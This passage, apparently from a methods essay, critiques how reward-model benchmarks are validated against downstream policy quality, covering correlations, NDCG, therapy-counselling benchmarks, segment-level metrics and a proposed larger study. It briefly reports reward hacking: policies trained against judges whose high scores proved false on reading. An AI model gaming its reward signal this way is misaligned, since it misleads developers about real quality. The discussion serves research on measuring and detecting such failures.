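The paper nevertheless calls accuracy on its benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. It supports the rankings with confidence intervals of about ±3 points for each accuracy. Those intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of test pairs, but not how the results might differ with six other reward models, which is the uncertainty that matters to a developer choosing a new one.

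The accuracies are also uncertain. A separate table on paraphrased responses in the paper gives Skywork-V2-8B an original accuracy of 62.0% instead of 68.5%. Using that table's figures would raise the best-of-16 correlation from 0.26 to 0.43.

The paper's most impressive result is an NDCG of 0.92 for best-of-n and 0.93 for PPO, against 0.66 to 0.70 for two older test sets. This version of NDCG gives each reward model about twice the weight of the next one down, so a random order of six averages 0.70, and an order that puts the best first and shuffles the other five averages 0.94. The high NDCG therefore reflects one correct choice, InternLM2-7B, which a random guess would get right one time in six. Yet the reward model with the lowest accuracy produced the second-best policy under both methods.

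### What counts as a good outcome

Even with a perfect gold reward and many reward models, a correlation describes results under only one optimisation method. In *Personalized RewardBench*, best-of-16 improved on the starting policy with all six reward models, but PPO without a KL penalty made the policy worse with two of them. The subject of the questions could also decide whether Skywork-V2-8B looks good or useless, since the PPO policy trained with it scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society.

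The length of training can matter as much. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with reasoning judges, gold scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. Stopping at 500 steps would have missed the faster rise. Larger judges without reasoning delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it, so their apparent advantage over smaller ones also depends on when training stops.

A metric can agree with the outcome measure used to validate it because both rely on the same reference responses. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) test reward models on counselling conversations that run over six sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. In each comparison, the better response is what the counsellor said in the original case, and the worse one is a model's response with a subtle fault, such as failing to listen. To validate the benchmark, they had each reward model choose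 the best of 16 responses to new prompts. They measured the quality of the chosen responses with BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations to measure similarity to a reference text, and the reference was again the counsellor's response.

A reward model that favours text resembling a counsellor's could therefore do well on both the benchmark and the outcome measure, but neither result would show that its choices help a client. A good response might take a different approach from the counsellor's, and a harmful one might reuse most of the same words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore is a surface-level measure that does not fully capture whether a response is therapeutically appropriate. They consider it stable enough to rank reward models, but a stable measure can still rank them wrongly if it consistently scores inappropriate responses above appropriate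 ones.

The reported Spearman correlation is 0.700 for PRMB (p ≈ 0.036) and 0.633 for RewardBench 2 (p ≈ 0.067). These p-values are consistent with a sample of nine reward models, which is also the number of single-number reward models on the PRMB leaderboard. With nine models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking can change the correlation by more than the difference between the two benchmarks. Only the PRMB result falls below the 5% threshold, but that is not evidence that PRMB predicts better.

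Licensed therapists checked the benchmark's labels, and their majority vote matched the labels on 96% of 200 sampled pairs. Asking the therapists to compare a few hundred of the selected responses would have tested the outcome measure too.

### What text-evaluation research can offer

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have worked on a similar problem for much longer, building metrics that score generated text and testing them against human ratings. Machine translation has an annual series of shared tasks for this, and an early paper in the series dates from 2007. Gehrmann found that less than 10% of citations are between research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics, and argues that reward-model researchers are repeating known mistakes.

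Validation studies can test a metric at the system level, by checking whether it ranks whole systems correctly, or at the segment level, by checking whether it ranks individual outputs correctly. A metric can do well on one test and badly on the other, because errors on individual outputs may cancel when averaged over a system. Training uses scores for individual responses, so Gehrmann recommends that reward-model benchmarks report segment-level results and check calibration. He classes RewardBench 2's accuracy as closer to a system-level test, which is odd, since the benchmark compares individual responses to the same prompt. However it is classed, he is right that accuracy ignores the size of score gaps.

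A segment-level correlation for reward models should be calculated within each prompt and then averaged. Pooling responses across prompts would mix in the arbitrary constant in each prompt's reward scores, which comparisons cannot determine.

Ties also need better treatment. Frick and colleagues leave out tied votes, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy but discards information. Suppose that people have a preference in 70 of 100 pairs and call the other 30 ties. Two reward models each rank 56 of the 70 correctly, so both have 80% accuracy. One gives nearly equal scores to 24 of the tied pairs, and the other does so for only 6. If a small enough gap in scores counts as a tie, and no other verdicts change, the first gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the second 62. The second would reward a policy much more for one answer than for another that is equally good. Testers must set the threshold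 for each reward model on separate data, because each has its own scale.

Gehrmann also shows the value of simple baselines. He ran CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a reward-model benchmark for translation, which nobody had done before. It scored 86% on English-to-Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so it isn't a general replacement. A validation study could likewise test whether a new metric predicts outcomes better than the reward model's parameter count does.

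Researchers in both fields must also decide how to combine results across subjects. Gehrmann notes that Frick and colleagues found pessimistic scores, which give weight to a reward model's weak areas, to be a better guide to the trained policy than average scores. Leaderboards that rank by average could therefore hide the weaknesses developers most need to know about.

### Choosing reward models by the metric

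A validation study usually examines reward models that were not selected using the metric under test. Once developers select models by that metric, the correlation the study found no longer applies to the models they choose.

Part of the loss in predictive power occurs even when no one games the metric. Suppose the metric and policy quality are normally distributed across reward models, with a correlation of 0.6. Among the top 10% by the metric, the correlation is only about 0.29, because these models' scores vary less while the other influences on policy quality vary as much as before. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 reward models, its expected metric score is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but the expected policy quality is only about 1.5 above.

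Developers also change their reward models to raise the score. They may add training data that resembles the test or keep the version that does best on it. If these changes double the variance of the scores without affecting the policies, a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.42. Gehrmann warns that relying on one leaderboard encourages this, and recommends that the field keep many different targets instead of following a few benchmarks.

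Fresh test data can reduce the problem. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena at any time, which would largely remove the advantage of having seen the old ones. But new data cannot restore the spread between reward models that was lost through selection, so the metric also has to be validated again on the models that developers now choose between.

### A study that would meet these objections

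A stronger study would test about 60 reward models from several families, all good enough that a developer might use them. With about 57 models, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two metrics whose correlations with the outcome are 0.4 and 0.6 and whose correlation with each other is 0.8. It would report any deliberately damaged reward models separately, since three of them were enough to reverse the sign of the PPO correlation in Malik and colleagues' results.

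The researchers would fix the metrics, stopping points and analysis before training. They would run best-of-n for every reward model, because it needs no training, and then reinforcement learning on one policy, saving checkpoints at several levels of KL divergence. They would try a smaller set of reward models on a second policy from a different family to see whether the ranking stays the same.

Repeated runs help estimate how much chance affects the result, but most of the budget is better used to test more reward models. Suppose chance contributes as much variance to a single run as differences between reward models do. A metric with a true correlation of 0.8 would then have an observed correlation of about 0.57 with one run per reward model and 0.69 with three. With 90 runs, testing 90 reward models once each would put the correlation about 6 standard errors above zero, compared with 4.4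 for testing 30 reward models three times each. Repeating the training twice for ten of the 60 reward models would add 20 runs and give a reasonable estimate of the noise.

Computing would be the largest cost. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for a reasoning judge for about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU-hours per run. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 80 runs would take about 614,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1.2 million, not counting any second policy. Reward models that return a single number would cost less. Shorter runs would too, but in that experiment they would have ended before the late change.

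To measure the outcome, people would compare a random sample of each final policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline, and checkable tasks would give a separate measure. At 300 comparisons per policy, 80 policies would need 24,000 judgments, about one and a half times the number of votes in PPE, and each win rate would have a standard error of about 3 points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take 2,500 comparisons per policy, or 200,000 in all, so a language-model judge would still have to do most of the grading, with the human sample used to correct it. The researchers should also read some of the highest-scored responses from every policy, because Liu and colleagues discovered that their best results were false by reading the outputs.
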